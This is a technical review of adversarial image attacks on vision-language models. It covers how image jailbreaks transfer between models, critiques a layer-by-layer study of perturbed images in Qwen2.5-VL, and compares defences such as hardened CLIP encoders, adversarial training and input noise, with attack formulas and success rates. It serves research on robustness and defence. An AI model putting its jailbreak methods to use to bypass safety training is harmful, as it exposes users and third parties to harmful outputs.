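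They then returned to Prismatic and attacked pairs of VLMs with optimised text. Some of the resulting jailbreaks also worked on held-out models, with success rates of up to 100%, while others failed completely on particular targets. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same language backbone, and the choice of vision encoder made little or no difference. The experiment confirms that text jailbreaks can transfer between these language backbones, but it gives no information about how the models handle images, because they received none.

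In the most informative test, Gupta and colleagues passed an image through the encoder and projector, then optimised a perturbation of the resulting vectors against the language model alone. These attacks transferred. They also compared how the VLMs represent 100 small photographs at different stages. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, the vectors of VLMs with the same language backbone were highly similar again. Gupta and colleagues infer that the projector blocks the transfer of image jailbreaks.

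The result fits the failed transfer to two-stage models, but it seems to conflict with the soft-prompt experiment. A perturbed vector inserted after the projector is much like a soft prompt, since both go straight into the language model, yet the soft prompts in that experiment did not transfer and the perturbed vectors did. The vectors probably transferred because many Prismatic models share a language backbone or use related ones. Vicuna, for instance, is a fine-tuned Llama model. If so, attacks after the projector transferred for the same reason that soft prompts transferred between versions of Llama, and they might fail between VLMs with unrelated backbones.

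An attacker who works after the projector also has an easier task, because they can use any vector that the language model could receive, while pixels can produce only some of those vectors. Part of the improvement may come from that freedom rather than from avoiding the target's projector.

Projectors cannot explain every failure either, because image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, an early-fusion model that has no separate encoder and so needs no projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these versions, too, represent images differently from one another.

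### Are pixels "data" or "representation"?

The hypothesis explains the failed image jailbreaks only if changing an image counts as a representation-space attack. Gupta and colleagues say it does. They regard text as the real data of a VLM and compare an image to a brain implant that alters brain activity directly.

The comparison makes sense for the language backbone, which learned from text and receives image vectors that need not match those of any word. But the attacker changes pixels, which are input data. Under the toy example's definitions, that is a data-space attack and should transfer exactly between two networks that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues also treat pixels as data in their own experiment with classifiers.

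The cos θ calculation also assumes that the attacker adds the same vector inside both networks. That holds for soft prompts but not for image jailbreaks, because each VLM computes its own vectors from the pixels. The 1.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how well image jailbreaks should transfer.

A simpler explanation is that two VLMs compute different functions. They describe ordinary photographs similarly because they trained on similar photographs, but nothing in their training makes them respond alike to the strange images that an unrestricted optimiser produces. The toy example rules out this explanation by assuming that the networks agree on every input.

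If researchers call an attack "representation-space" because it fails to transfer, the label cannot explain why it fails. They can avoid this circularity by taking the similarity measurements before running an attack and using them to predict whether it will transfer. For soft prompts, the cosine measure separated the groups of models that shared attacks from those that did not. The evidence for images is weaker, and Gupta and colleagues caution that neither measure has proved sufficient to predict transfer.

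### Why misperception may travel further than control

Some image perturbations do transfer, such as those Huang and colleagues computed on public CLIP encoders, which made VLMs with other encoders misdescribe pictures. Any explanation of why the jailbreaks failed to transfer also has to fit this result. The two results are compatible if the attacks depend on different components.

Developers train a projector on images paired with text so that it gives the backbone usable information about what the images show. Suppose a perturbation makes the encoder's output for a picture of a mountain resemble its usual output for a shark. Any well-trained projector should then pass on something that the backbone interprets as a shark, because its training covered vectors of that kind. If several encoders respond to the same perturbation in this way, the mistake will appear in several VLMs.

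A jailbreak image computed through a complete model does not have to resemble any particular object. It can produce vectors that no photograph would, and training on photographs does not determine how a projector converts them. Two projectors may therefore agree closely on ordinary images but convert these vectors quite differently. On this reading, attacks that cause misperception exploit features that encoders share, while attacks that control the backbone depend on one model's projector.

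This is an interpretation, and the studies behind it differ in more than the attacker's goal. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their images against complete models, while most of the transferable misperception attacks used encoders alone. The jailbreaks also had to meet a much stricter standard, a harmful and useful answer to each of many requests, whereas an untargeted misperception attack succeeds with any wrong description. Misperception attacks that aim for one chosen description are held to a stricter standard than untargeted ones, and they can transfer poorly too, as Cao and colleagues found on commercial models.

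Gupta and colleagues list similar differences in discussing earlier image attacks that transferred. Some used images with recognisable harmful content, some produced generally toxic text without making the model follow instructions, and some needed a new image for each goal. They write that it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

Whether encoders share features also depends on what "shared features" means. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to SigLIP with the top 20% for each of two CLIP encoders. The overlaps were 0.156 and 0.095, and chance would give about 0.111. Encoders therefore do not seem to rely on the same parts of a picture. They could still respond alike to a pattern an attacker spreads across the whole image, but these measurements do not test that.

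*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested perturbations on four models that match images with text. Transfer success varied substantially between pairs of models, and an attack that transferred well from one model to another did not necessarily transfer well in reverse. Each pair probably has some weaknesses in common, and some models are probably easier to exploit than others, since a single set of weaknesses common to all encoders would not produce this pattern.

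### Later jailbreaks that did transfer

Several later papers report image jailbreaks that also worked on models with a different projector, which suggests that control of the backbone does not always depend on one model's projector.

In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an image made against MiniGPT-4's encoder raised the average success rate on five other open models from 14.5% to 53.5%, but the rate on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision rose only from 10% to 17.5%. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), one image made on Qwen2-VL-7B raised the success rate, compared with no attack, from 6% to 52% on five other open models and from 20% to 32% on three commercial models. In *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), images made on Qwen3-VL-8B had success rates of 70% and 79% on two other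 open models, 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The last of these is not pure transfer, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the target models' recorded responses to guide the attack. They compared their attack with FORCE, another recent method, which is designed to make a jailbreak depend less on features specific to one model. FORCE reached 66% and 75% on the same two open models.

The wording of a request can account for some of an attack's success, so Schaeffer and colleagues' test without an image is relevant here too. Cui and colleagues ran this control on four of their open target models. On LLaVA, the text alone succeeded 91% of the time, so the image added almost nothing. On the other three, the text alone succeeded at most about 10% of the time, and adding the image raised this to between 30% and 72%.

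These results rule out the strict version of the interpretation, that an unfamiliar projector is enough to block a jailbreak. The images reached each target as pixels and went through that target's own encoder and projector. The results fit better with the suggestion that the 2024 attacks had too much freedom. Schaeffer and colleagues had warned that optimising the images differently might change their findings, and said they were not ruling out transferable attacks.

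A weaker version of the claim may still hold. An image optimised without constraints on one model tends to exploit that model's peculiarities, including those of its projector, but an image that relies on patterns many models interpret similarly can jailbreak many of them. Cui and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both explain their results in roughly this way. If they are right, transferable jailbreaks would resemble misperception attacks in depending on what encoders have in common. However, their main experiments compare complete models, so they cannot show whether the encoder, the projector or the backbone made the difference.

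Image jailbreaks may also transfer more easily in the future even if the attacks don't improve. Gupta and colleagues cite research arguing that AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, jailbreaks that in 2024 worked only on near-copies of a model would begin to work on a wider range of systems.

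## Tracing a corrupted image through one model, layer by layer

*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows perturbed images through one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the encoder to the last layer of the language backbone. It concludes that an attack's success depends mainly on the backbone's language priors and much less on the encoder. No other study argues so directly that the outcome is decided after the encoder, but several of the paper's measurements fit that conclusion poorly.

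### A low loss and a correct caption

The researchers first computed perturbations meant to make the model caption a photograph "A coconut." The attack's loss fell almost to zero, which should mean the model assigned this caption a probability near 1. Yet when the model generated a caption on its own, it described the photograph correctly and did not mention a coconut.

Part of the explanation lies in how such attacks compute their loss. Each token that a language model writes depends on the tokens before it. Following the model's own choices during the attack would be slow, so attackers use teacher forcing. At every step they supply the preceding words of the target, whatever the model would have written. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, write this loss as:

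L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here q is the user's question and yₜ is the t-th token of the target. The loss therefore includes the probability of "coconut" after "A", even if the model would have begun its own caption with "The". In that case, its prediction after "A" would not affect the caption.

However, teacher forcing can't explain an arbitrarily large gap. If every target token has a probability above one half, a model that always picks the most probable token will write the target word for word. For a three-token target, an average loss below 0.23 guarantees this, because the three losses then add up to less than 0.69, the loss of a single token with probability one half. A near-zero loss and a correct caption can occur together only if something else differed between the attack and the test, such as the prompt or the rounding of pixel values.

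Arokiaraj and colleagues credit Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) with first noticing the gap, in *Image Hijacks*. But *Image Hijacks* also shows that attacks trained with teacher forcing can work in free generation. Its attacks on LLaVA used the same kind of loss, and the best of them made the model write a chosen sentence exactly in every test.

### The experiment on Qwen2.5-VL

Arokiaraj and colleagues took 200 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255. They chose a coconut as the target because it is far in meaning from every object category in COCO. The attack had two stages of 500 steps each. The first used only the encoder, with no text prompt. The second refined the perturbation using the complete model and the teacher-forced caption.

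They then sorted the images into three groups. In 38 "susceptible" images, the first-stage loss fell below 0.5 and the target word appeared in the model's caption. In nine intermediate images, the loss fell below 0.5 but the word did not appear. In the other 153 images, labeled "resistant", the loss stayed at 0.5 or above.

Simple properties of the photographs, such as texture, colour and the number of objects, explained only about 7% of the variation in first-stage loss. The subject seemed to matter more. Between 50% and 67% of the photographs of trucks and trains were susceptible, but none of those of birds or beds were.

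The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to follow the target word through the model. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which here has 152,064 tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows which token would score highest if the model stopped there. Tokens are ranked by score, with the highest at rank 1. If an attack moves "coconut" from rank 14,000 to rank 9,000, the model is closer to writing the target word but still very far from doing so.

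The table shows the average rank of "coconut" before and after the attack. A negative shift is a move towards the target. The ranks before the attack are calculated from the published shifts and the published ranks after the attack.

| Group | Images measured | Projector: clean, attacked | Shift | Last layer: clean, attacked | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | 14,438, 8,714 | −5,724 | 18,978, 15,224 | −3,754 |
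| Intermediate | 9 | 12,532, 10,258 | −2,274 | 20,404, 17,172 | −3,232 |
| Resistant | 50 of 153 | 12,190, 8,571 | −3,619 | 18,207, 19,787 | +1,580 |

In the resistant images, the shift changed sign around layers 15 to 18 of the 28-layer backbone. By the last layer, the attack had pushed "coconut" further from the top than it was for the clean photograph. Arokiaraj and colleagues infer that the perturbation corrupts the encoder's output about equally in every image, and that the backbone then amplifies the corruption in some images and suppresses it in others.

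### Does the backbone decide?

The way the researchers formed the groups undermines this inference. They called an image resistant because the encoder-only attack had done badly on it, so the groups were bound to differ at the encoder. A weaker corruption might fade on its way through the backbone without being actively suppressed. The researchers call the shifts at the projector comparable, but the shift was about 1.6 times larger for the susceptible images. Their description has some support, because the attacked ranks at that point were almost the same, 8,714 and 8,571, and the susceptible images moved further only because they started further away.

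The shift in the susceptible images shrank from −5,724 at the projector to −3,754 at the last layer, so there is no sign of amplification here either. The paper, however, describes the shift as having strengthened.

The nine intermediate images matter most for the original puzzle, because they combine a low loss with a caption that leaves out the coconut. Their shift went from −2,274 to −3,232, further towards the target, whereas late suppression should have turned it positive. Nine images are too few to establish much, but this result doesn't support late suppression. The encoder stage succeeded on 47 images in total, and for the other 38 (81%) the model did write the target word.

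Another result suggests that an attack's outcome can be partly predicted before the backbone runs. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the projector's output for attacked images. Given one susceptible and one resistant image, it would rank them correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the clean versions. They caution that the figure may be inflated because the group labels depend on a loss computed from the same representation.

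The logit lens also works poorly at the projector, because its matrix was trained to read the last layer. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of encoders and language models, and in every one the lens gave an interpretable reading for less than 25% of image vectors at the lower layers. Comparing the vectors with those of words in real sentences worked far better, so the vectors held information that the lens missed. In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens could read a hat and a bowl from the earliest layers but a plate only from the middle layers onward. A shift of a few thousand places at the projector is therefore weak evidence of how badly an image has been corrupted.

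Arokiaraj and colleagues do not specify which positions the last-layer figures describe. They applied the lens both at the image positions and at the position where the model writes its next word. If the figures describe the image positions, the vectors involved cannot directly affect the answer, because no later layer reads them.

### The same rank for every image

The study's other main argument concerns the step where the model has "A" in its context and must choose the next token. At this step, "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this an architectural constant, meaning that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's predictions at this step.

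The model should score thousands of words at least slightly differently for a photograph of a bird than for one of a truck, so an identical rank in every case may simply mean that the image never reached this measurement, perhaps because of an error in the code. This is only a suspicion. The probability of the first token did change under attack, so any such error would have to affect only the second step.

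The rank is also incompatible with a near-zero loss. If 3,487 tokens are at least as probable as "coconut", its probability can be at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least ln 3,488, or about 8.2. The researchers suggest that low losses on the other tokens hide the failure on this one, but even if the other two losses were zero, the average over the three tokens would be at least 2.7.

Results from other attacks on the same model are evidence against a fixed limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted a success only if the reply matched a chosen target character for character. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded in 26.8% of cases, and a version with momentum, the kind Arokiaraj and colleagues used, succeeded in 21.6%. Two methods with better optimisers reached 85.6% and 88.0%.

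In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of those two methods, which they developed after projected gradient descent failed to control LLaVA's output. They blame the failure partly on projected gradient descent's abrupt cut-off at the budget limit, which they replaced with a smooth function. Their experiments used different targets and so don't replicate the coconut attack, but they suggest that some of the "resistant" images withstood it only because the optimiser was weak.

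### Corrupted vectors and correct answers

These objections don't rule out the narrower claim that a corrupted embedding need not produce a corrupted answer. The best evidence for it is an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL in which Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the attacked image fixed and changed the question. The attack succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original question, 15.0% when they rephrased it, and 0.3% with an unrelated question. The model's encoder does not receive the question, so its output stayed the same, and the difference must arise in the backbone.

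The protection is limited, however. Also optimising the image to hold the backbone's attention raised the success rate to 79.0% with rephrased questions and 66.2% with unrelated ones.

Corrupted vectors may also change an answer without giving the attacker control of it. *VisInject* (2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and attacked images. The attack disrupted 66.4% of the answers, but only two contained the attacker's text word for word.

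For the same reason, an image that is hard to push toward one target may be easy to corrupt in other ways. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B without a particular target. They degraded its descriptions with budgets between about 0.5/255 and 1.3/255, less than a tenth of the budget in the coconut experiment.

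### The experiment that would settle it

Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-by-layer evidence is correlational and covers one model and one target caption. The change of sign around layers 15 to 18 could be where the backbone suppresses the target, or only where an earlier difference becomes visible. Activation patching could distinguish the two, but the researchers report that they could not run it with their current code.

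Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer by replacing its output. Suppose the clean photograph shows a truck. A researcher runs the model on it and stores the internal vectors, then runs the model on the attacked copy. In a third run, again on the attacked copy, the researcher replaces the output of one component with the stored clean version. Let Δ be the score for "truck" minus the score for "coconut". The effect of the replacement is then:

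recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_attacked) / (Δ_clean − Δ_attacked).

A value of 1 means the replacement fully restores the clean preference, and 0 means it has no effect. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out that a linear classifier can show only that a layer contains some information. Patching can show that the information influences the output.

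Restoring every image vector at the projector would undo any attack through the image, so it would not help locate the decision. A better test of suppression would restore only the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 15 to 18, where Arokiaraj and colleagues suspect a correction enters. If these networks suppress the coconut in resistant images, replacing their outputs with clean ones, which contain no such correction, should make "coconut" more likely. To test the encoder's part, the researcher could scale the corrupted vectors so that both groups of images start with an equally strong shift, then check whether the model's answers still differ between the groups.

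In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment without adversarial perturbations. They showed nine VLMs pictures such as a blue banana and replaced some of each model's internal vectors with those from a run with a yellow one. Replacing the vectors at the image positions of one backbone layer switched between 51% and 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, while replacing those at the text positions switched at most 2%.

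Their results also suggest caution about layers 15 to 18. They looked for the layer where the visible colour overtakes the expected one, then tried to improve the models' answers by adjusting vectors at different layers. In InternVL2, adjusting the crossover layer raised accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, while adjusting layer 3 raised it by up to 3.8. They conclude that the crossover layer is useful for observing the decision but is the wrong place to try to change it.

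Several other studies come close to the missing experiment. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added random noise, rather than an adversarial perturbation, to the image vectors in four families of VLM and then restored clean values. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) disabled layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that jailbreaks succeeded much more often without layers 12 to 14. Their result concerns safety behaviour, which may depend on different layers from those used to describe a picture.

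*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) did intervene on adversarial inputs, in models that control robots from camera images. Weakening one internal feature linked to the attack raised one model's task success from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack. The feature therefore contributes to the failures, but the experiment does not separate the encoder's role from the backbone's.

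No published study appears to have patched activations between a clean photograph and its adversarial copy to find where the model's misperception arises. For now, the more direct causal evidence comes from experiments that replace the encoder.

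## Replacing the vision encoder with a hardened one

If attacks succeed because the encoder is fragile, a VLM with a more robust encoder should withstand them better. Several teams have tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by replacing its usual CLIP encoder, computing new attacks on the complete model, and measuring how well it still described pictures. These experiments are the closest thing to a controlled test of the third meaning of "weakest link", the component whose repair would improve security the most.

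### An encoder that fits the old model

The standard way to harden a network is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to respond correctly to the perturbed inputs. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to the encoder alone. Their method, FARE, starts from a copy of the CLIP encoder and adjusts the copy's weights to:

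minimise Σₙ max ‖E_new(xₙ + δ) − E_old(xₙ)‖², where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The maximum represents an attack on the new encoder. For each training image xₙ, ten steps of projected gradient descent search for the perturbation δ that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the old encoder's output for the clean image. Training alternates this attack with updates to the new encoder's weights that shrink the distance. The method needs no labels or captions. Schlarmann and colleagues ran it for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original CLIP.

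This objective lets a developer swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else. The maximum includes the case of zero perturbation, so if the loss reached zero, the two encoders would give identical outputs for clean training images. The projector and backbone would still receive the vectors they were trained to use.

In practice the match is imperfect, because the loss does not reach zero and it compares the summary vector that CLIP matches with text, whereas LLaVA reads the patch vectors. On clean photographs from COCO, LLaVA's CIDEr captioning score fell from 115.5 with the original encoder to 102.4 with FARE. CIDEr measures how much a caption's words and short phrases overlap with those in several human-written captions, giving more weight to rarer words and phrases. Zero means no overlap, and good models score above 100 on COCO.

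The original model scored 3.1 and the FARE version 40.9 under attack with a budget of 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write one of six chosen sentences, using 25 photographs per sentence and 10,000 optimisation steps. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with FARE.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. They reported a COCO score of 44.3 at 8/255, against 41.6 for FARE. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, later retrained both encoders at a higher image resolution and tested them with a stronger attack. FARE did better in that test, scoring 17.9 against 15.0 for Sim-CLIP.

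### Encoders hardened on web-scale data

Malik and colleagues' main experiment compares these two encoders with others that underwent far more adversarial training. They used one of these, AdvXLCLIP-L, for most of their later tests. It learned to match images with captions from the web while an attacker perturbed the images to break the match. A larger encoder trained the same way scored slightly higher on captioning, but AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as LLaVA's original encoder, so size cannot explain the difference between those two. AdvXLCLIP-L's vectors need not resemble the original encoder's, so Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it, using only ordinary images.

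Each complete model was tested against two attacks. The basic attack took 100 steps and used one correct caption or answer to compute the loss. The stronger attack tried several correct captions or answers, then ran again at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed. The table gives average scores on two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The attacks used 500 images from each dataset.

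| Encoder | Captioning: clean | Basic attack, 8/255 | Strongest attack, 8/255 | Question answering: clean | Basic attack, 8/255 | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
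| AdvXL-G, web-scale, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web-scale only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Under the strongest attack, the web-scale encoder kept more than three times as much of the captioning score as FARE, and did better on clean images too. FARE's score was two thirds lower under the strongest attack than under the basic one, so a hardened model tested only with a basic attack can look much safer than it is.

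AdvXL-G's advantage over FARE comes mostly from the encoder. Malik and colleagues treat FARE as a plug-in baseline, so part of its deficit could come from a language model that never adapted to it, but this is unlikely. When they fine-tuned the whole language model around each encoder, FARE averaged 13.6 on captioning under the strongest attack, barely more than before, and AdvXL-G averaged 35.1. The web-scale encoder also beat both ordinary CLIP and FARE in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and connects it to the encoder differently.

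It is less clear which part of the encoder's training made the difference. Malik and colleagues blame FARE's limits on the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original vectors. But FARE was also trained only on two passes over ImageNet, and they did not test its objective on web-scale data. They also conclude that training on images together with text matters more than scale, because the encoder hardened on ImageNet alone did poorly. But that encoder is a smaller network, and it was trained on less data as well as without captions. Testing an encoder hardened on web-scale images without text would separate the effects of text and scale, but they did not include one.

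In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that training with text helps. They kept a plug-in design and a loss like FARE's, but added a second loss that keeps each perturbed image close to its own caption and away from another one. They report better results than FARE on classification, captioning and question answering.

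Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a second test of web-scale hardening in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained their encoder on about 5.8 billion samples, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. LLaVA with this encoder scored 76.4 on COCO under a multi-stage attack at 8/255, compared with 30.4 with FARE and 2.6 with ordinary CLIP. The encoder is larger than the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The replication is also not fully independent, because Wang and Xie helped develop the AdvXL encoders that Malik and colleagues used.

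### Training the rest of the model

A defender could also leave the encoder alone and teach the projector and the backbone to cope with corrupted vectors. Malik and colleagues tried this by adding adversarial training to the stage in which LLaVA learns to follow instructions. For an image x, a question q and a correct answer y, the training objective is:

minimise max −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

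The maximum is over perturbations of up to 4/255, computed anew for each image in three attack steps. The encoder stayed frozen, so only the projector and the language model could adapt.

With ordinary CLIP, this lowered the model's clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and its clean question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while its scores under the strongest attack stayed close to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had already tried a similar procedure on a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP and got what they call "a completely crashed model".

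Malik and colleagues suggest that fragile visual features destabilise the connection between images and language. A perturbed image can make ordinary CLIP produce vectors that have little to do with what the image shows. A backbone trained to answer correctly from such vectors may learn to guess from the question, which would also explain why it performs worse on clean images.

The same training did help a model with the web-scale encoder. Under the strongest attack, its captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and its question-answering score from 25.9% to 30.2%. But on clean images, its captioning score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and its question-answering score from 51.9% to 49.4%.

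The two teams got opposite results from letting the encoder keep learning at this stage. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, unfreezing it reduced the captioning score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues let their encoder learn at a twentieth of the normal rate, and their model's scores at 8/255 rose from 76.4 to 81.3 on COCO captions and from 41.1% to 52.4% on a question-answering test. The slower rate may have protected what the encoder had already learned, but neither team tested this.

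### Two encoders in one model

Some VLMs use two vision encoders and give the backbone the output of both. Malik and colleagues found that a robust encoder does not compensate for a fragile one. Under the basic attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 75.6 on COCO with AdvXL-G alone, 8.4 with ordinary CLIP alone, and 10.9 with both. Adding FARE to AdvXL-G similarly lowered the score to 49.3, close to the 46.7 with FARE alone.

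On clean images, the model with both AdvXL-G and CLIP scored 125.9, almost the same as with CLIP alone and well above the 110.4 with AdvXL-G alone. The backbone had probably learned to rely on CLIP because CLIP was more useful for ordinary photographs. Its training didn't teach it to switch to AdvXL-G when CLIP's output became unreliable. The result is some evidence against the idea that the backbone filters out corrupted vectors, because it made little use of AdvXL-G's more reliable encoding of the same image.

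The encoder also largely determined whether an attack transferred. Malik and colleagues computed perturbations on complete LLaVA models with the same language model but different encoders. Images made against the ordinary CLIP version at 8/255 left the FARE version with a COCO score of 114.1, only slightly below its clean score. Images made against the FARE version cut the CLIP version's score from 126.5 to 44.9. Neither set of images did much damage to the models with web-scale encoders.

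By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. This fits the view that a jailbreak must also suit the projector and the backbone.

### Jailbreaks through a hardened encoder

A hardened encoder also weakens jailbreaks that rely on perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. With the original encoder, the model complied with 12 requests when the image was clean, 24 at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 28 at 32/255. With FARE, it complied with 13, 15 and 16. The hardened encoder prevented most of the additional compliance caused by the attack at these two budgets, but the model still complied with about a third of the requests even when the image was clean. At 64/255, the FARE version complied with 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and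 warn that it may overestimate robustness.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger version with about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. An automatic classifier counted the toxic responses.

| Model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Web-scale encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Web-scale encoder, rest of model adversarially trained | 196 | 252 | 261 |

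At the smallest budget, every hardened encoder cut the number of toxic responses by more than half. At 128/255, where a pixel value can change by half its range, FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP, while the web-scale encoder still halved the count. Malik and colleagues give no figures for clean images, so the prompts alone may account for some of the remaining 200 or so toxic responses. Ordinary CLIP's counts do not rise with the budget, which suggests that chance in the optimisation affects the results. The small gain from training the rest of the model may therefore be noise, although it appears at all three budgets.

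Hardening the encoder against perturbations does much less against harmful requests written into the image as readable text. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that replacing LLaVA's encoder with FARE lowered the success rate of one such attack, FigStep, only from 36% to 34%. Their own method, which concentrates adversarial training on the projector, reduced the rate to 4%. They conclude that training the projector has more effect than training the encoder. However, the full method also trains the language model to avoid harmful answers, which may account for much of the improvement.

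Perturbations can turn into readable text when the encoder is robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make their hardened LLaVA write a chosen sentence, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the resulting images seemed to contain parts of that sentence. The attack succeeded 3.3% of the time on their best model, compared with 65% on FARE.

### Adding noise before the encoder

Training an encoder on web-scale data takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for defences that leave the model unchanged. One is to add random noise to every image before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The noise raised its scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models and had little effect on its scores on clean images.

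Random changes to the pixels disrupt an adversarial perturbation because it is a precise pattern. The main content of the photograph is spread over many pixels and survives moderate noise.

Malik and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They used cosine similarity, which is at most 1, to compare the projector's output for a clean image with its output for the attacked copy. As they added more noise to the attacked copy, the average similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise was moving the vectors back towards their clean values before they reached the language model.

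The similarity is only a rough guide to answer quality. When the web-scale encoder was combined with adversarial training of the rest of the model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise, yet that model still loses about half of its captioning score under the strongest attack. An average over many vectors can hide a few changes that greatly affect the answer.

How well noise protects a model depends on what the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues call their setting black-box, although their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only the details of the noise. They also tested an attacker who knows that the defender adds noise, and who therefore computes a perturbation that works on average across many noisy copies of the image. Noise still helped substantially against this attacker, but they state that the improvement does not extend to a fully informed attacker who adapts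 to the defence. They recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers with less knowledge.

Other studies of noise assume a weaker attacker. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), such defences are commonly tested on CLIP classifiers against an attacker who is unaware of the defence and computes the perturbation on the undefended model. *FPT-Noise* (2025) and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) both adjust the amount of noise to each image. *ReACT-CLIP* bases this on how much the encoder's output shifts between low and high noise. *FPT-Noise* reports raising CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 0.07% to 56.86%. Unless the attack takes the defence into account, such figures measure how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

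### The cost of a hardened encoder

Hardening an encoder against small, deliberate image changes can make it worse at handling ordinary ones. Malik and colleagues measured how much captioning scores fell as various kinds of image damage became more severe. Between light and heavy fog, the score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, compared with 84% and 61% with two hardened encoders, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L. As images lost contrast, it fell by about 95% with the hardened encoders and 31% with ordinary CLIP. The hardened encoders handled JPEG compression better than ordinary CLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that hardened versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most tests of natural variation.

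Hardened encoders can also make a model more likely to report objects that are not in the picture. On POPE, which tests for this error and gives higher scores to models that make it less, LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE, and 83.4 with the web-scale encoder. A company that processes clear photographs from strangers might accept these drawbacks, but they would matter more in an outdoor camera system that has to work in fog.

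### How much the encoder accounts for

Judging by these experiments, the encoder is fairly clearly the first component to repair against attacks that cause misperception. Replacing LLaVA's encoder raised the captioning score under the strongest attack from 1.1 to 41.6. Adversarial training of the projector and language model then added 1.9 points, but it did harm when the original encoder was kept. In question answering, the new encoder added 25.9 percentage points and the further training added 4.3. The attacker had the weights of each hardened model and computed new perturbations for it, so these gains do not depend on keeping the repair secret.

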